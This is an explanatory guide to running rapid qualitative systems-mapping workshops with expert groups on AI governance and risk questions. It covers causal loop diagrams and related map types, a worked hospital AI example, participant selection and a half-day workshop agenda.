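# Rapid Qualitative Systems Mapping with Expert Groups for AI Governance and Risk Questions

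## What a qualitative systems map is and what a rapid one is for

A systems map is a diagram of the factors in a problem and the causal influences among them. In the most common kind, the causal loop diagram, arrows connect short phrases such as "incident reports filed" or "public trust in AI products". Each arrow has a plus or minus sign, and the mapmakers label any closed loops the arrows form. The map is qualitative if the arrows have no equations or quantities attached. Rapid qualitative systems mapping brings a small group of experts together to draw such a map in hours or days. British government work on obesity, child protection and electric cars has used systems maps. In AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use AI, the exercise comes early, while a ministry or research group is still deciding what to study, forecast or regulate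 through legislation.

### Variables, links and loops

*Systems Mapping* (Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, 2022), a handbook on seven mapping methods, counts anything as a variable if it makes sense to think of it moving up or down some scale. Nobody needs to have measured it, so "public trust" qualifies. "Technology" doesn't qualify because the word covers too many different things. For the same reason, "regulation" is a poor variable on an AI map, while "number of models that must pass a test before release" is usable.

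A link is an arrow from one variable to another that it influences. Its polarity is plus if the two variables change in the same direction and minus if they change in opposite directions, other things equal. The sign doesn't show whether the change is welcome. Workshop participants often think it does, and Barbrook-Johnson and Penn call this the most common confusion they meet. For example, if more cyberattacks lead companies to spend more on security, the link is a plus, regardless of whether either change is welcome.

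Sometimes a group cannot agree on an arrow's sign because the map is missing a variable. A higher price brings in more money per sale but may put buyers off, so an arrow from price to revenue has no clear sign. Once the group adds "sales", each arrow has a clear sign. Price lowers sales, sales raise revenue, and price raises revenue for any given number of sales.

Interest on a bank balance creates a simple loop. A higher balance earns more interest, which raises the balance further. At 5 per cent, £1,000 earns £50 in the first year and £52.50 in the second. A closed chain of links that amplifies a change in this way is a reinforcing loop. If the account holder also spends more when the balance is higher, that spending lowers the balance. This second chain is a balancing loop because it counteracts the change that started it.

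To find the type of any loop, multiply the signs of its links:

sign of the loop = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ, where each s is +1 or −1

A loop is reinforcing if the product of its link signs is positive and balancing if the product is negative. A plus link passes a change on in the same direction and a minus link reverses it, so the product shows whether the change returns to its starting point in its original direction or reversed. Because two reversals cancel out, a loop with an even number of minus signs (including zero) is reinforcing, and a loop with an odd number is balancing. The interest loop is reinforcing because it has two plus links, while the spending loop is balancing because it has one plus and one minus.

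The words "other things equal" matter most for variables that accumulate. The link from interest to balance is a plus, yet if interest drops from £50 a year to £20, the balance keeps growing. The plus sign means only that the balance ends up lower than it would otherwise have been. The UK Government Office for Science teaches the same-direction test in *An introductory systems thinking toolkit for civil servants* (updated 2023) as a rule of thumb chosen for simplicity.

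An AI loop has the same shape as the interest loop. More capable models attract investment, and investment pays for the chips and researchers that make models more capable. Both links are plus, so the loop is reinforcing. A group might then add a longer loop in which capability raises the number of harmful incidents, incidents raise the number of legal restrictions, restrictions lower investment, and investment raises capability. One of the four links is minus, so this loop is balancing. But a disagreement about a single link can change a loop's type. An expert who thinks that more capable models make fewer mistakes would put a minus on the first link. With two minuses the loop would be reinforcing, because greater capability would lead to fewer incidents, lighter restrictions, more investment and still more capability.

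A delay, usually drawn as a short double bar across the arrow, marks an influence that takes a long time to work. For example, investment in AI raises capability partly through data centres, which take time to build. In a balancing loop, a delay can make the system overshoot or swing back and forth, because the correction arrives late and continues after it is no longer needed. The boundary is the choice of which factors to include in the map. If the group in the example had mapped only laboratories and investors, it would have found a growth loop and nothing to check it, so the boundary would have settled much of the result before anyone drew an arrow. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn count this choice among the hardest in a mapping project.

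### Where the method comes from

The feedback diagrams come from system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities change over time. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1950s. Managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the company's hiring and layoff rules by hand and showed that they could cause the swings even without the wider business cycle.

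Forrester's early work contains no causal loop diagrams. According to Barbrook-Johnson and Penn, practitioners adopted them later to explain the design of a finished simulation. Simple ones appeared in *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report on population and resources, and a 1975 textbook by Michael Goodman suggested drawing them at the design stage too. They became a method in their own right only gradually. A rapid qualitative map is thus the first step of a longer procedure, without the later steps, and practitioners still disagree about whether that step is enough on its own.

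A second tradition comes from political science. *Structure of Decision* (Axelrod, 1976) introduced the "cognitive map", a drawing of the structure of a decision maker's stated beliefs about a problem, and applied it in five policy areas. Cognitive maps use much the same arrows and signs as causal loop diagrams, but a cognitive map is correct if the decision maker really believes what it shows, even if the belief is false. A map that six experts draw in an afternoon fits neither tradition well, because its arrows represent claims about the world but the only evidence for them, at first, is that the six experts believe them.

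Group model building brought the two concerns closer together. In this branch of system dynamics, the people who know or own a problem help to build the causal model. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn treat Jac Vennix's 1996 textbook as its foundational text. They urge modellers to involve participants even in the technical stages, so that participants challenge the model and expose its bad assumptions instead of waiting for an answer.

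In participatory systems mapping, a group builds one large causal map, usually with 20 to 100 variables, and then examines parts of it by following the arrows out from a variable that matters to them. Its developers were dissatisfied with a numerical technique they had used in an earlier project, published in 2013. That technique assigns a strength to every link and computes how a change spreads through the map. They came to worry that the researchers' mathematical assumptions often affected the results more than anything the participants had contributed. They are not neutral about a method they invented, but the worry is a serious one for any quick exercise. If a group has half a day and no data, someone has to make up the numbers, probably the facilitator.

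Officials have adopted the method, though some have reservations. The best-known example is the obesity map that the Government Office for Science published in 2007, a causal loop diagram so dense that critics call it a "horrendogram". The toolkit for civil servants nevertheless cites it with approval, alongside the Munro review of child protection, the Hackitt report on building regulations and fire safety, and the electric-vehicle map in the government's Net Zero Strategy. Designers at the UK environment department are more wary. In Public Policy Design's *From systems maps to system stories* (2025), they observe that the maps often make sense only to the people who made them, and say they want a version in which more colleagues could take part.

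### What "rapid" and "qualitative" mean

"Rapid" means that the whole exercise, from choosing the question to checking the draft, takes between a few hours and a few weeks. The toolkit allows one to two hours for a light-touch causal loop diagram of the key interactions, and another hour to work out how to explain a simple map to outsiders. Consulting more people takes longer. People's busy schedules are also a reason to keep the exercise short. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn recall that organisers could once expect two days of people's time and are now lucky to get half a day.

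These times are short by the standards of the field. CECAN's *LLMs for systems mapping* (2025), guidance from a British research centre for policy evaluation, warns that systems mapping can be labour-intensive and explores using large language models to support it. *Using NLP to create preliminary causal system maps* (2025) proposes drawing on journal papers through automated text analysis. It points out that maps typically rest on stakeholders' opinions and do not use all the available literature. A rapid exercise is especially open to this criticism because its participants have little time to look anything up.

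"Qualitative" means that nobody simulates the map, which limits what it can show. Suppose the bank account earns 5 per cent interest a year and its holder spends 3 per cent of the balance each year. After ten years, £1,000 has become about £1,219. If the holder spends 7 per cent instead, the balance falls to about £817. Both accounts have the same map, with one reinforcing loop and one balancing loop, so a reader can't tell from the signs which account is growing.

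A simulation supplies the missing quantities. The modellers write equations for the rates of change, choose starting values, compare the results with past data, and run the model forward under different policies. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn illustrate this with a 2018 model of the Maldives by Florian Kapmeier and Paulo Gonçalves. Tourism grows there, tourists cause pollution, and pollution makes the islands less attractive to tourists. A group could sketch those loops quickly, but it took the simulation to show that policies that increased access or capacity led to a boom in visitors and then a crash, whereas lowering prices did not.

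That kind of result can take months of work. Drawing the stocks and flows for a small part of a system takes only an hour or two by the toolkit's estimate, and most of the work is in the equations, data and testing. The finished model lets a team estimate how large changes will be and how soon they will happen, see which loop dominates at which time, and check how far the answer depends on each assumption. A rapid map can't do any of this, but it is quicker to make and can more easily include factors that lack data. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn note that simulation modellers tend to favour factors with data behind them, although nothing in the method requires it. Trust between a laboratory and its regulator, for example, is much easier to include in a qualitative map than in an equation.

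### Scoping, and why AI policy invites it

A rapid map shows how factors are connected but not how strongly, so it is best suited to scoping, which means deciding which questions, factors and options a later study or policy process should cover. The toolkit for civil servants divides policy design into four stages: confirming the goal, understanding the system, designing and testing interventions with others, and implementing and evaluating them. Teams use causal loop diagrams in the first two stages and are expected to move back and forth between them, since mapping the problem may show that they have set the wrong goal. Simulation comes later, as does the search for leverage points, which are places where a small intervention is expected to have a large effect.

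In forecasting, scoping comes before estimating probabilities. Forecasters answer questions somebody has already written, each with a checkable outcome and a date. A panel given only questions about AI capability may answer them very well and still miss the development that mattered. If the map shows that investment depends on legal restrictions, and that restrictions depend on incidents, then restrictions and incidents both belong on the list of candidate questions.

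The toolkit also has a test for whether a problem is complex enough to need a map. The criteria are whether the team understands what causes the problem, whether stakeholders and experts agree on what to do, whether the surroundings are stable, and whether the aim is a short-term goal or lasting change on a broad scale. AI policy tends to be complex on all four. Model developers, cloud companies, the businesses that deploy AI, courts and several governments all affect one another, and they disagree about both the problem and the remedy. The test is loose, and many contested policy problems would pass it. Some AI questions, such as which form a company should use to report an incident, would fail it and don't need a map.

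Feedback is the stronger reason for making a map. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, criticises laws that sort AI systems into risk categories and attach duties to each. Paz argues that companies respond by splitting or relabelling products to stay below a threshold, or by passing the risk to the businesses that use them, so harm moves somewhere less visible while compliance improves. Paz wants regulators to first map the actors, their incentives and the feedback loops that amplify or dampen harm. The argument is based on the general behaviour of complex systems, not on measured effects of any AI law, so it gives a reason to look for such responses but no estimate of their size. Paz does not consider a map sufficient and also calls for simulating regulations before governments adopt them.

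For many AI questions, though, the data for a simulation do not yet exist. Mandatory reporting of AI incidents is new, for example, so there are few past figures to test a model of its effects against. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn recommend participatory mapping when a team lacks either the data to set up and check a model or enough understanding to build one. The toolkit also warns teams against overrating parts of the system because they have plenty of data, or underrating parts because they have little. In AI, scores on capability tests are easy to find, while good figures on how a hospital or a bank uses a model are much rarer.

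Deadlines narrow the choice further. A model that takes six months to build can't inform a consultation that closes in eight weeks, and companies may have replaced the products it describes by the time it is ready. But a group can find out in two hours that its members disagree about whether more capable AI models cause more incidents or fewer, and make that question the top priority for study.

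## Choosing the question, the kind of map and the experts

Before inviting anyone, the organiser has to choose the outcome the map will explain, then the kind of map, then the people who will draw it, because a group with half a day can't spend most of it deciding what to talk about. Many organisers choose the kind of map first. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn observe that people often pick one because they have used it before or because somebody asked for it.

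### The focal question

"AI risk" is too vague to map because it doesn't name anything that can rise or fall. A computer security specialist and an employment lawyer would draw two different systems. *How to design a Participatory Systems Mapping process* (Penn and Barbrook-Johnson, 2022) advises starting from a particular problem or an outcome that matters, then narrowing it by place, policy area or period. A health ministry worried about AI tools that help doctors diagnose disease might ask, "What will raise or lower the number of patients who come to harm through AI diagnostic tools in English hospitals between 2027 and 2032?" The number of patients harmed is a variable. Specifying England settles which regulators and courts to include, and the group can leave out influences too slow to matter within five years.

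To test a draft question, the organiser can ask two or three experts to sketch the outcome as a line over time. If they can't, the outcome isn't a variable. If one sketches deaths and another sketches complaints, the question could refer to either outcome and needs clearer wording. *An introductory systems thinking toolkit for civil servants* recommends this kind of graph and suggests extending the line to show the futures the team wants, expects and fears. The toolkit allows 30 to 60 minutes for drawing the graph and writing a one-sentence statement of the problem and the goal.

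A question can pass this test and still be a bad one if it assumes that a remedy works. "How will licensing make hospital AI safer?" has an outcome, but a group that starts there will probably draw a straight chain from licence to safety. Penn and Barbrook-Johnson often add policies to a map only at the end, after the outcomes and their other causes, so that participants don't just redraw a familiar theory. If the ministry has already chosen licensing and wants to check its logic, it would do better to use a theory of change diagram, which sets out the steps from one intervention to its intended results. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn that such diagrams encourage optimism and can leave out the wider system.

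A question like "How many patients will come to harm in 2030?" is better suited to forecasters, because the answer is a number. A question can also involve changes that happen at very different speeds. For example, doctors may lose trust in a tool within a week of a bad error, while medical schools may take ten years to change what they teach. If both links matter, the group should at least mark the slow one with a delay, or narrow the period the question covers until only one link falls within it.

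The choice of outcome also favours some people's concerns over others'. If the ministry maps only harm to patients, the map has no place for patients whose cancers an AI tool would have caught earlier. Penn and Barbrook-Johnson warn that participants may feel someone is imposing an agenda on them, and advise telling them that they can add, redefine or question the outcomes. According to CECAN's *Participatory systems mapping resource guide*, the two now usually start from several outcomes instead of one. They suggest asking stakeholders for outcomes by email beforehand, perhaps limited to two per group. Even that can be too many for a rapid exercise, because four groups could supply eight outcomes, leaving only 12 places for causes on a map of 20 variables.

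### The kind of map

Four kinds of map are realistic choices for a small expert group. They look alike from a distance, but their arrows mean different things.

| Kind of map | What an arrow means | Time | Questions it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal loop diagram | One variable pushes another in the same or the opposite direction | One to two hours for a light version | Which loops could make the problem grow, settle or resist a remedy? |
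| Participatory systems map | The same, with notes on who controls each variable and who cares about it | A workshop, then several rounds of review | Whom would a change affect, by what route, and who could act? |
| Fuzzy cognitive map | An influence with a number attached, for its size or its certainty | A workshop, plus time to agree the numbers and test the results | Which variables respond most, if the group's assumptions are right? |
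| Control-structure map | A command, or information that comes back | Probably days or weeks, since analysts need records of the system | Who could prevent a loss, and what do they need to know? |

For a causal loop diagram, Barbrook-Johnson and Penn advise starting with a "core system engine", the few variables and loops that seem to drive everything else. They also advise stopping at about 20 variables in the first draft. In the hospital example, the engine might be a balancing loop in which using more tools produces more known errors, the errors reduce doctors' trust, and lower trust leads hospitals to use fewer tools. Choosing the engine takes judgement and gives the person running the exercise a lot of power. This kind of map is of little use if the system has no important loops.

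A participatory systems map uses the same signs but collects more information about each variable. Penn and Barbrook-Johnson record how easily each party can control the variable, how much it matters to them, and how exposed it is to outside change. Suppose the hospital map shows that harm depends heavily on the time doctors have to check a tool's output. If hospital managers control that time and manufacturers don't, a ministry that had planned to regulate only manufacturers would have reason to consider rules for hospitals too.

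Barbrook-Johnson and Penn were dissatisfied with one numerical technique, fuzzy cognitive mapping. Practitioners interpret the numbers on its arrows, usually between −1 and +1, in two incompatible ways. Under the first interpretation, 0.5 means that raising the first variable by one unit raises the second by half a unit. Under the second, which goes back to a 1986 paper by Bart Kosko, the number represents how certain the group is that the first variable causes the second, not the size of the effect. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn find that many published studies use the second interpretation in their calculations but the first when describing their results.

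A small example shows how fragile the results can be. Suppose a group thinks that more AI tools lead directly to more harm (+0.6). It also thinks that more tools lead hospitals to check more of the output (+0.8), and that checking reduces harm (−0.7). One extra unit of tools then changes harm by:

0.6 + (0.8 × −0.7) = +0.04

Harm rises slightly. If the group had written 0.9 instead of 0.8, the result would have been −0.03 and harm would have fallen, but workshop participants can't tell these two values apart.

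The calculation method can matter just as much. On the certainty reading, the software passes each result through a "squashing function" that keeps it within fixed limits. With the 0.9 weight, a function that simply cuts off values beyond ±1 gives −0.03, while the hyperbolic tangent, a common S-shaped function, gives about +0.10. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn that the choice of function can reverse a result, and they treat the output as a prompt for discussion. They cite a 12-factor map of deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon from 2009, which was used to compare the current situation with limits on infrastructure, limits on exports and a mix of policies. In such comparisons, only the ranking of the factors is meaningful, and the steps in the calculation do not represent years.

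Control-structure maps come from system safety engineering. The boxes are people, organisations and machines, and the arrows are the commands they give and the information they get back, so there are no plus or minus signs. Engineers use these maps in STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to look for hazards before an accident, for example by asking what would happen if a command came too late or not at all. They also use them in a related method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), to examine past accidents.

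Walsh and Schulker (2025), in *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, worked through an incident in which a health system used a model to choose patients for an extra-care programme. Their analysis had five steps:

1. They collected the facts. Developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict each patient's future costs, which stood in for medical need. Hospitals automatically enrolled patients above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation. Black patients in the programme turned out to be significantly sicker than white patients with the same score.
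2. They drew the control structure. Engineers trained the model, administrators approved it, and the model enrolled patients or referred them to doctors.
3. They asked what each party was responsible for, what part it played in the loss and why. The engineers, for instance, knew little about the medical and social context and had no better measure of need available.
4. They looked for flaws in the structure as a whole. Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how the model performed in use.
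5. They recommended changes, such as predicting the number of active chronic conditions instead of costs.

A causal loop diagram of the same case would show why the problem might get worse, whereas the CAST map shows who could have noticed it. Patients who use fewer medical services generate fewer claims, which leads to a lower score and then to less care. If the developers later retrained the model on the new claims, the loop would close and the gap could widen by itself.

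For early scoping, a causal loop diagram is usually the best choice if the team suspects that companies, users or regulators will respond to one another. A participatory systems map is better if the main question is who gains, who loses and who can act. A control-structure map needs a definite system with known controllers, so it suits a particular product or incident better than a broad question about future law. A fuzzy cognitive map is hard to justify in half a day. None of the four is a forecasting tool. In Barbrook-Johnson and Penn's matching of methods to purposes, the only ones listed for forecasting are system dynamics simulations and Bayesian belief networks, which attach probabilities to a map without loops.

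### When another method serves better

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over two or more rounds. It is a better choice than mapping when a ministry needs a probability or a ranking, when the experts can't meet, or when junior people won't contradict senior ones face to face. It is weaker at explaining causes, because two experts can both answer "20 per cent" for opposite reasons. Some teams therefore draw a map first and take its open questions to a Delphi panel.

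In a scenario exercise, participants describe several futures and assess how a plan would fare in each. This makes more sense than a map when the main uncertainty is an outside event, such as a court ruling that makes hospitals liable for every AI error. The ruling could change which variables matter and how they connect, so a map of present arrangements would be a poor guide to what follows.

A risk taxonomy sorts cases into categories, and officials need one to count incidents or divide up responsibility for them. Before turning to the extra-care programme, Walsh and Schulker used an existing taxonomy to select cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. They chose cases where an AI system had caused tangible harm or a near miss. In 100 of these incidents, they found seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were death or injury and damage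 to property, and neither the losses nor the hazards were unique to AI. A regulator can use a list like this to decide what to record, but Walsh and Schulker needed CAST to explain why incidents happened.

### Whom to invite

Penn and Barbrook-Johnson suggest asking who affects the system and whom it affects, who knows it from daily work, who has an overview, and whom people usually overlook. They recommend a small group with one representative from each sector, and perhaps a provocateur to challenge the accepted view. For the hospital question, the group could consist of a doctor who uses the tools, a manager who buys them, a developer, a regulator, a machine-learning researcher, a lawyer and a patient representative.

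Six to 12 people is a sensible range for a single table, though the mix of people matters more than the number. In a three-hour workshop without instructions or breaks, seven people would each have about 25 minutes to speak. Twelve people, the number of researchers behind a 2025 map of dementia and urban environments, would have 15 minutes each. The toolkit's sample account of a mapping project mentions a workshop for 40, which would leave less than five minutes each unless the organiser split them into smaller groups.

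The mix of experts matters because the group can only draw what its members know. A map with 20 variables has 380 possible arrows (20 × 19). If nobody thinks of one variable, the map loses 38 possible arrows and every loop through that variable. Six machine-learning researchers would probably include the tool's accuracy and the quality of its training data, but they might never think of how tired the night staff are or whether patients know they can complain. The engineers in the extra-care case had a similar blind spot, and Walsh and Schulker recommended including subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of such models.

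Penn and Barbrook-Johnson accept a quick exercise with a few insiders for pooling expert knowledge about a specific problem in a well-known system, provided the organiser takes care not to overlook what happens "on the ground". Few AI policy questions concern a well-known system, because AI products and the ways people use them change so quickly. There are therefore practical as well as moral reasons to include people whom AI systems affect. A patient or a nurse may be the only person who knows how a tool performs in everyday use.

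One patient among six specialists may say very little. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn recommend separate workshops where employees won't talk freely in front of a boss or where groups have a history of conflict. A shorter option is a one-hour session with patients beforehand, so that their variables are already listed when the specialists arrive. The organiser can also ask the specialists what absent groups would care about, although the answers will be guesses. Groups that feel others have repeatedly sidelined them may resent being included only at the end.

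Penn and Barbrook-Johnson say that a mapping session needs longer when the participants are more varied, disagree more or differ more in power. An organiser with a fixed half-day should therefore simplify the map before reducing the number of participants, for instance by limiting the group to its 20 most important variables or to strong links only.

AI developers often know things that nobody else in the room does, such as which tests a company runs before release and which failures it sees most often, but their employers have money at stake in the answer. A developer who argues that "amount of testing before release" has little effect on harm may be right, protecting the company, or both. The group would lose too much knowledge without developers, so it is better to include them and manage the conflict of interest. The organiser should ask everyone to declare their interests, including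 academics with company funding and campaigners with a public position. The organiser can also invite people from more than one company, prevent the companies from choosing the outcome, and record who proposed each disputed link and on what grounds.

Confidentiality affects what participants will say. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn usually rely on a note-taker because an audio recording can inhibit people who feel they are on the record. For participants from AI companies and regulators, the invitation should state whether the report will name them, whether it will link remarks to organisations, and who will see the notes. Listing participants anonymously makes it easier for them to speak candidly but stops readers from judging the selection. One compromise is to publish each person's role and type of employer without the name. Some developers will have signed agreements that prevent them from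 describing internal tests. The organiser needs to know this before the workshop, because readers might otherwise mistake the resulting gap in the map for a finding.

### What helps and hinders the method in government

A well-chosen group can still produce a map that nobody uses. *Civil Servant and Expert Perspectives on Drivers, Values, Challenges and Successes* (Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 31 British civil servants from 17 departments and other public bodies, and with five outside experts. The interviews covered systems thinking in general, of which mapping is one part. The researchers recruited civil servants who had used systems thinking or shown interest in it, so the results probably understate resistance among civil servants as a whole.

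The most common obstacle was a lack of time and resources, which 25 of the 36 raised. Fourteen said colleagues didn't know the concepts or tools, ten mentioned a reluctance to think in a new way, nine said people stopped using the results, and eight mentioned a lack of evidence that the approach had helped. Five mentioned staff turnover. One interviewee described a department that had disbanded its systems team, apparently because others saw it as an expense and a distraction.

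Twelve interviewees cited networks of practitioners across departments as something that had worked, and seven cited protected space to practise. For the future, 17 wanted leadership from the top and 17 wanted more education and training.

A group that has never seen a causal map will spend part of its half-day learning the notation. Sending a one-page example with the invitation would save some of that time. Officials may change jobs, so it helps to have two of them look after the map and to have a senior sponsor agree in advance which decision the map will inform.

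Some interviewees also doubted the maps themselves. One expert told Nguyen and colleagues that nobody would trust a model built from two sessions of talk, especially one with 300 variables. Another complained of causal loop diagrams so large that they were "just like spaghetti". A civil servant found qualitative maps quite good at showing connections, but said the next question is often which connection matters more. The sponsor should know before the workshop that a qualitative map won't answer that question.

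## Running the workshop and drafting the map

A group can draft a readable map in half a day if the organiser has settled the question and planned the session in detail beforehand. Practitioners of group model building plan with scripts, which are written, timed procedures for single activities such as listing variables. Andersen and Richardson describe their own scripts in *Scripts for Group Model Building* (conference paper 1994, journal article 1997). They divide the day into blocks of about 15 minutes and change the task several times an hour, because a group that stays too long on one kind of task tends to get stuck on a single issue.

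### A half-day agenda

This agenda is for eight experts working on the hospital question: what will raise or lower the number of patients who are harmed by AI diagnostic tools?

| Time | Step | What participants do | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Briefing | Hear the question, the confidentiality rules and one worked example of a loop | A shared question and notation |
| 9:20 | Silent listing | Write variables alone, one to a sheet | 40 to 50 sheets, with many duplicates |
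| 9:30 | Pooling and merging | Read out one sheet each in turn, merge duplicates, repair names, vote | About 12 defined variables |
| 10:10 | Drawing links | Name the direct causes of the outcome, then the causes of those | A rough map with a sign on every arrow |
| 11:10 | Break | Rest while the modeller redraws the map | A legible copy |
| 11:25 | Finding loops | Trace closed chains, work out their type, name them | Three to six loops, each with a short story |
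| 12:00 | Challenging the map | Write objections alone, then discuss them | Corrections and a list of disputed links |
| 12:40 | Closing | Hear a summary and agree the next steps | Tasks, owners and dates |

The session ends at 13:00. Published timings give a rough idea of what fits into four hours. *Anatomy of a group model-building intervention* (Luna-Reyes, Martinez-Moyano and colleagues, 2006) describes two four-hour sessions from 2001 in which five people from a research centre examined a New York State project to build an information system for homeless shelters. Listing and ranking variables took 15 to 20 minutes, and drawing the causal structure took about 90. Sketching graphs of the main variables usually takes another 45 to 60 minutes. Eight people need longer to list variables, so this agenda leaves the graphs to the preparation stage and allows only an hour for drawing the causal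 links.

The briefing should be short. Andersen and Richardson want the whole group working within 20 to 30 minutes of the start. Each participant can also say in one sentence what they hope for or fear from the session. Luna-Reyes and colleagues allow half an hour for this exercise, partly because people who come wanting to make a speech will otherwise do so later, at a worse time.

Everyone then writes variables alone for ten minutes. Luna-Reyes and colleagues use silent writing to get the widest range of ideas and to avoid anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first idea people hear. If a senior regulator opens by blaming poor training data, the next few suggestions will probably concern data too, and a nurse who was about to mention night shifts may decide they are the wrong kind of answer. If the nurse has already written "night shifts" on a sheet, the idea will still reach the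 board.

To pool the sheets, participants take turns reading one aloud, starting with the most junior person, until all the sheets have been read. Andersen and Richardson consider this far more effective than open brainstorming because no faction dominates and the ideas tend to come out in order of importance. They base this on experience and don't cite a controlled comparison, but taking turns requires little extra effort. Eight people with six sheets each have 48 sheets, which take 24 minutes to read at 30 seconds a sheet, leaving 16 minutes for merging and voting.

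The facilitator can quickly fix an unclear variable name by asking for its units. A group that agrees on "oversight" may find that one member means inspections per year and another means the minutes a doctor spends checking each result. The Systems Thinker's *Selecting Variable Names for Causal Loop Diagrams* recommends removing verbs and words such as "good" or "bad", so "improving staff training" becomes "hours of staff training". The vote that follows favours variables several people already know about and could eliminate the one that only the nurse could have supplied, so the facilitator can let the group keep two low-scoring variables if somebody argues for them.

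To draw the links, the facilitator writes the outcome in the middle of the board, asks what directly raises or lowers it, and then asks the same about each answer. A link is direct if it would remain with every other variable on the map held fixed. For example, if more AI tools lead to more harm only because each doctor has more results to check, an arrow straight from tools to harm merely repeats that route. Groups need this test because they often begin by linking every variable to every other, as Luna-Reyes and colleagues found. If an arrow needs a long explanation, The Open University's *causal loop diagrams* suggests redefining the variables or adding another between them.

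Some loops will be visible by the break, but asking a group directly for more works badly. Andersen and Richardson found that it produced rather arbitrary stories that often missed the most important feedback. They had more success comparing two quantities and asking what happens when they become badly unbalanced. In the hospital case, these could be the number of AI results and the number of doctors available to check them. If each doctor has far too many results to check, the hospital may hire staff or stop adding tools, which brings the number per doctor back down.

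*Scriptapedia*, a handbook of scripts (Hovmand, Rouwette and colleagues, 2011), calls this the ratio exercise and notes that its loops are almost always balancing. A facilitator who used only this exercise could end up with a map on which every problem corrects itself. The group should therefore also look for ways the problem could make itself worse. For instance, rushed doctors might miss errors, and those errors might lead to repeat scans that add to the queue.

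A memorable name helps people discuss a loop. *Revealing Hidden Dynamics in Collaboration*, by Black, Greer and colleagues, describes a 14-hour workshop in 2025 about seven non-profit organisations whose joint venture never became independent. As the venture grew stronger, its members feared losing clients and status to it, so their support rose and fell. The group called this balancing loop "coopetition", and Black and colleagues say the name helped the researchers make sense of findings that had seemed contradictory.

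Before the group challenges the map, the modeller puts the redrawn version beside the original and asks whether the new version still shows what people meant. Then, before any formal tests of the map, each participant spends five minutes alone writing down one arrow that looks wrong, one missing variable and one objection that an absent group would raise. If the group can't agree on the sign of an arrow, the recorder should note both signs and the reasons for each, since a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

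The modeller should close the workshop by summarising the map as three or four short causal stories, because tired participants won't remember the detail. The group then decides who will check the disputed links and when the draft will go out for comment. Andersen and Richardson advise against closing with evaluation forms, which leave people unenthusiastic, and they think agreement on policy is unlikely this early.

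### Who runs the session, in a room or online

Andersen and Richardson divide five roles among a team of two to five people. The facilitator leads the discussion and watches how the group is getting on. The modeller listens for causal structure, redraws the map and reports back to the group. The recorder takes notes and photographs the board. The process coach plans the timetable and adjusts it during the day. The gatekeeper represents the client organisation, where they work, and helps choose participants. Three people are enough for a half-day workshop if the facilitator also keeps time and the official who commissioned the map acts as gatekeeper. One person isn't enough, because nobody can redraw the map and watch eight participants at the same time.

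The person who writes down the group's ideas has a lot of influence, because their choices about what to record affect where the conversation goes next. Luna-Reyes and colleagues therefore write down every idea, including those that don't fit. Their facilitator put one awkward remark, "Bob used negative experience", in a hexagon of its own. On an AI question, the person writing should be someone whose employer has no stake in the answer.

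New facilitators can use existing scripts. Hovmand and colleagues use a template with 19 fields, including materials, timings, steps and how to tell whether the activity worked. They grade each script as best practice, promising or still under development. In the 2011 edition, the script for finding places to intervene had the lowest grade, and its timings were blank. A later edition, *Scriptapedia 5.0*, has more than 40 scripts and sample agendas.

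Hovmand and colleagues argue that scripts are meant to limit facilitators' discretion, as checklists do for pilots, and that people can only improvise if they have a plan to depart from. They are responding to facilitators who find scripts too rigid for unpredictable groups. They concede that a script can give a novice false confidence. A rehearsal with colleagues is an easy way to check whether that confidence is justified.

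A rapid exercise is rapid mainly for the experts, because preparation takes more time than the workshop. The two four-hour sessions that Luna-Reyes and colleagues documented took 68 hours of the client group's time and 155 hours of the facilitation team's. The team spent 45 of its hours formulating the simulation model and 20 on a small demonstration model. The remaining 90 hours amount to 45 per session.

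These timings come from rooms with large whiteboards and blank walls, so an online session needs some changes. For the silent listing, participants can type into a private form. On a shared whiteboard everyone would see the first entries, which brings back the anchoring that the silence was meant to prevent. Drawing is harder online and works best if only the modeller moves the arrows while the others speak or type. Two two-hour sessions on different days are easier to sit through than four hours on screen. They also give the modeller a day to redraw the map, though some participants may miss the second session. The organiser should turn off automatic recording and transcription unless everyone has agreed to them.

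### Why the map is always a selection

Each of n variables can influence n − 1 others, so a map has n(n − 1) possible links. As n grows, checking them all soon takes longer than a workshop allows.

| Variables | Possible links | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 56 minutes |
| 12 | 132 | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 20 | 380 | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 30 | 870 | 14 hours 30 minutes |

The hour scheduled for links is enough for a full check of only eight variables. Even the 14-hour workshop on the joint venture could not have covered 30 variables this way.

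Splitting the group still leaves most of the possible links unchecked. If three subgroups take ten variables each, each has 90 possible links to check, and together they cover 270 of the 870. The other 600 connect variables assigned to different subgroups. If the doctors, developers and lawyers each form a subgroup, those 600 are the links no single profession would think of.

A missing link between two variables on a finished map can therefore mean that the group considered the link and rejected it, or that the group never discussed it. To let readers tell the difference, the recorder can list the rejected links and count the pairs the group discussed. A group that discussed 60 links among 30 variables covered about 7 per cent of the possible links.

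Working backwards from the outcome is a sensible way to choose which links to discuss, but it tends to miss side effects. A group that starts from patient harm may never ask what else a new testing rule would change, such as how many small companies can afford to sell to hospitals. The facilitator can set aside ten minutes to pick two likely policies and follow their effects forwards.

### Starting from a blank sheet or a draft

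A group that starts with a blank sheet decides on every arrow itself, without anyone telling it what to think, but this takes longer. The group that Luna-Reyes and colleagues describe spent 90 minutes on the structure of its map, even though the facilitators had chosen the two central quantities during the break.

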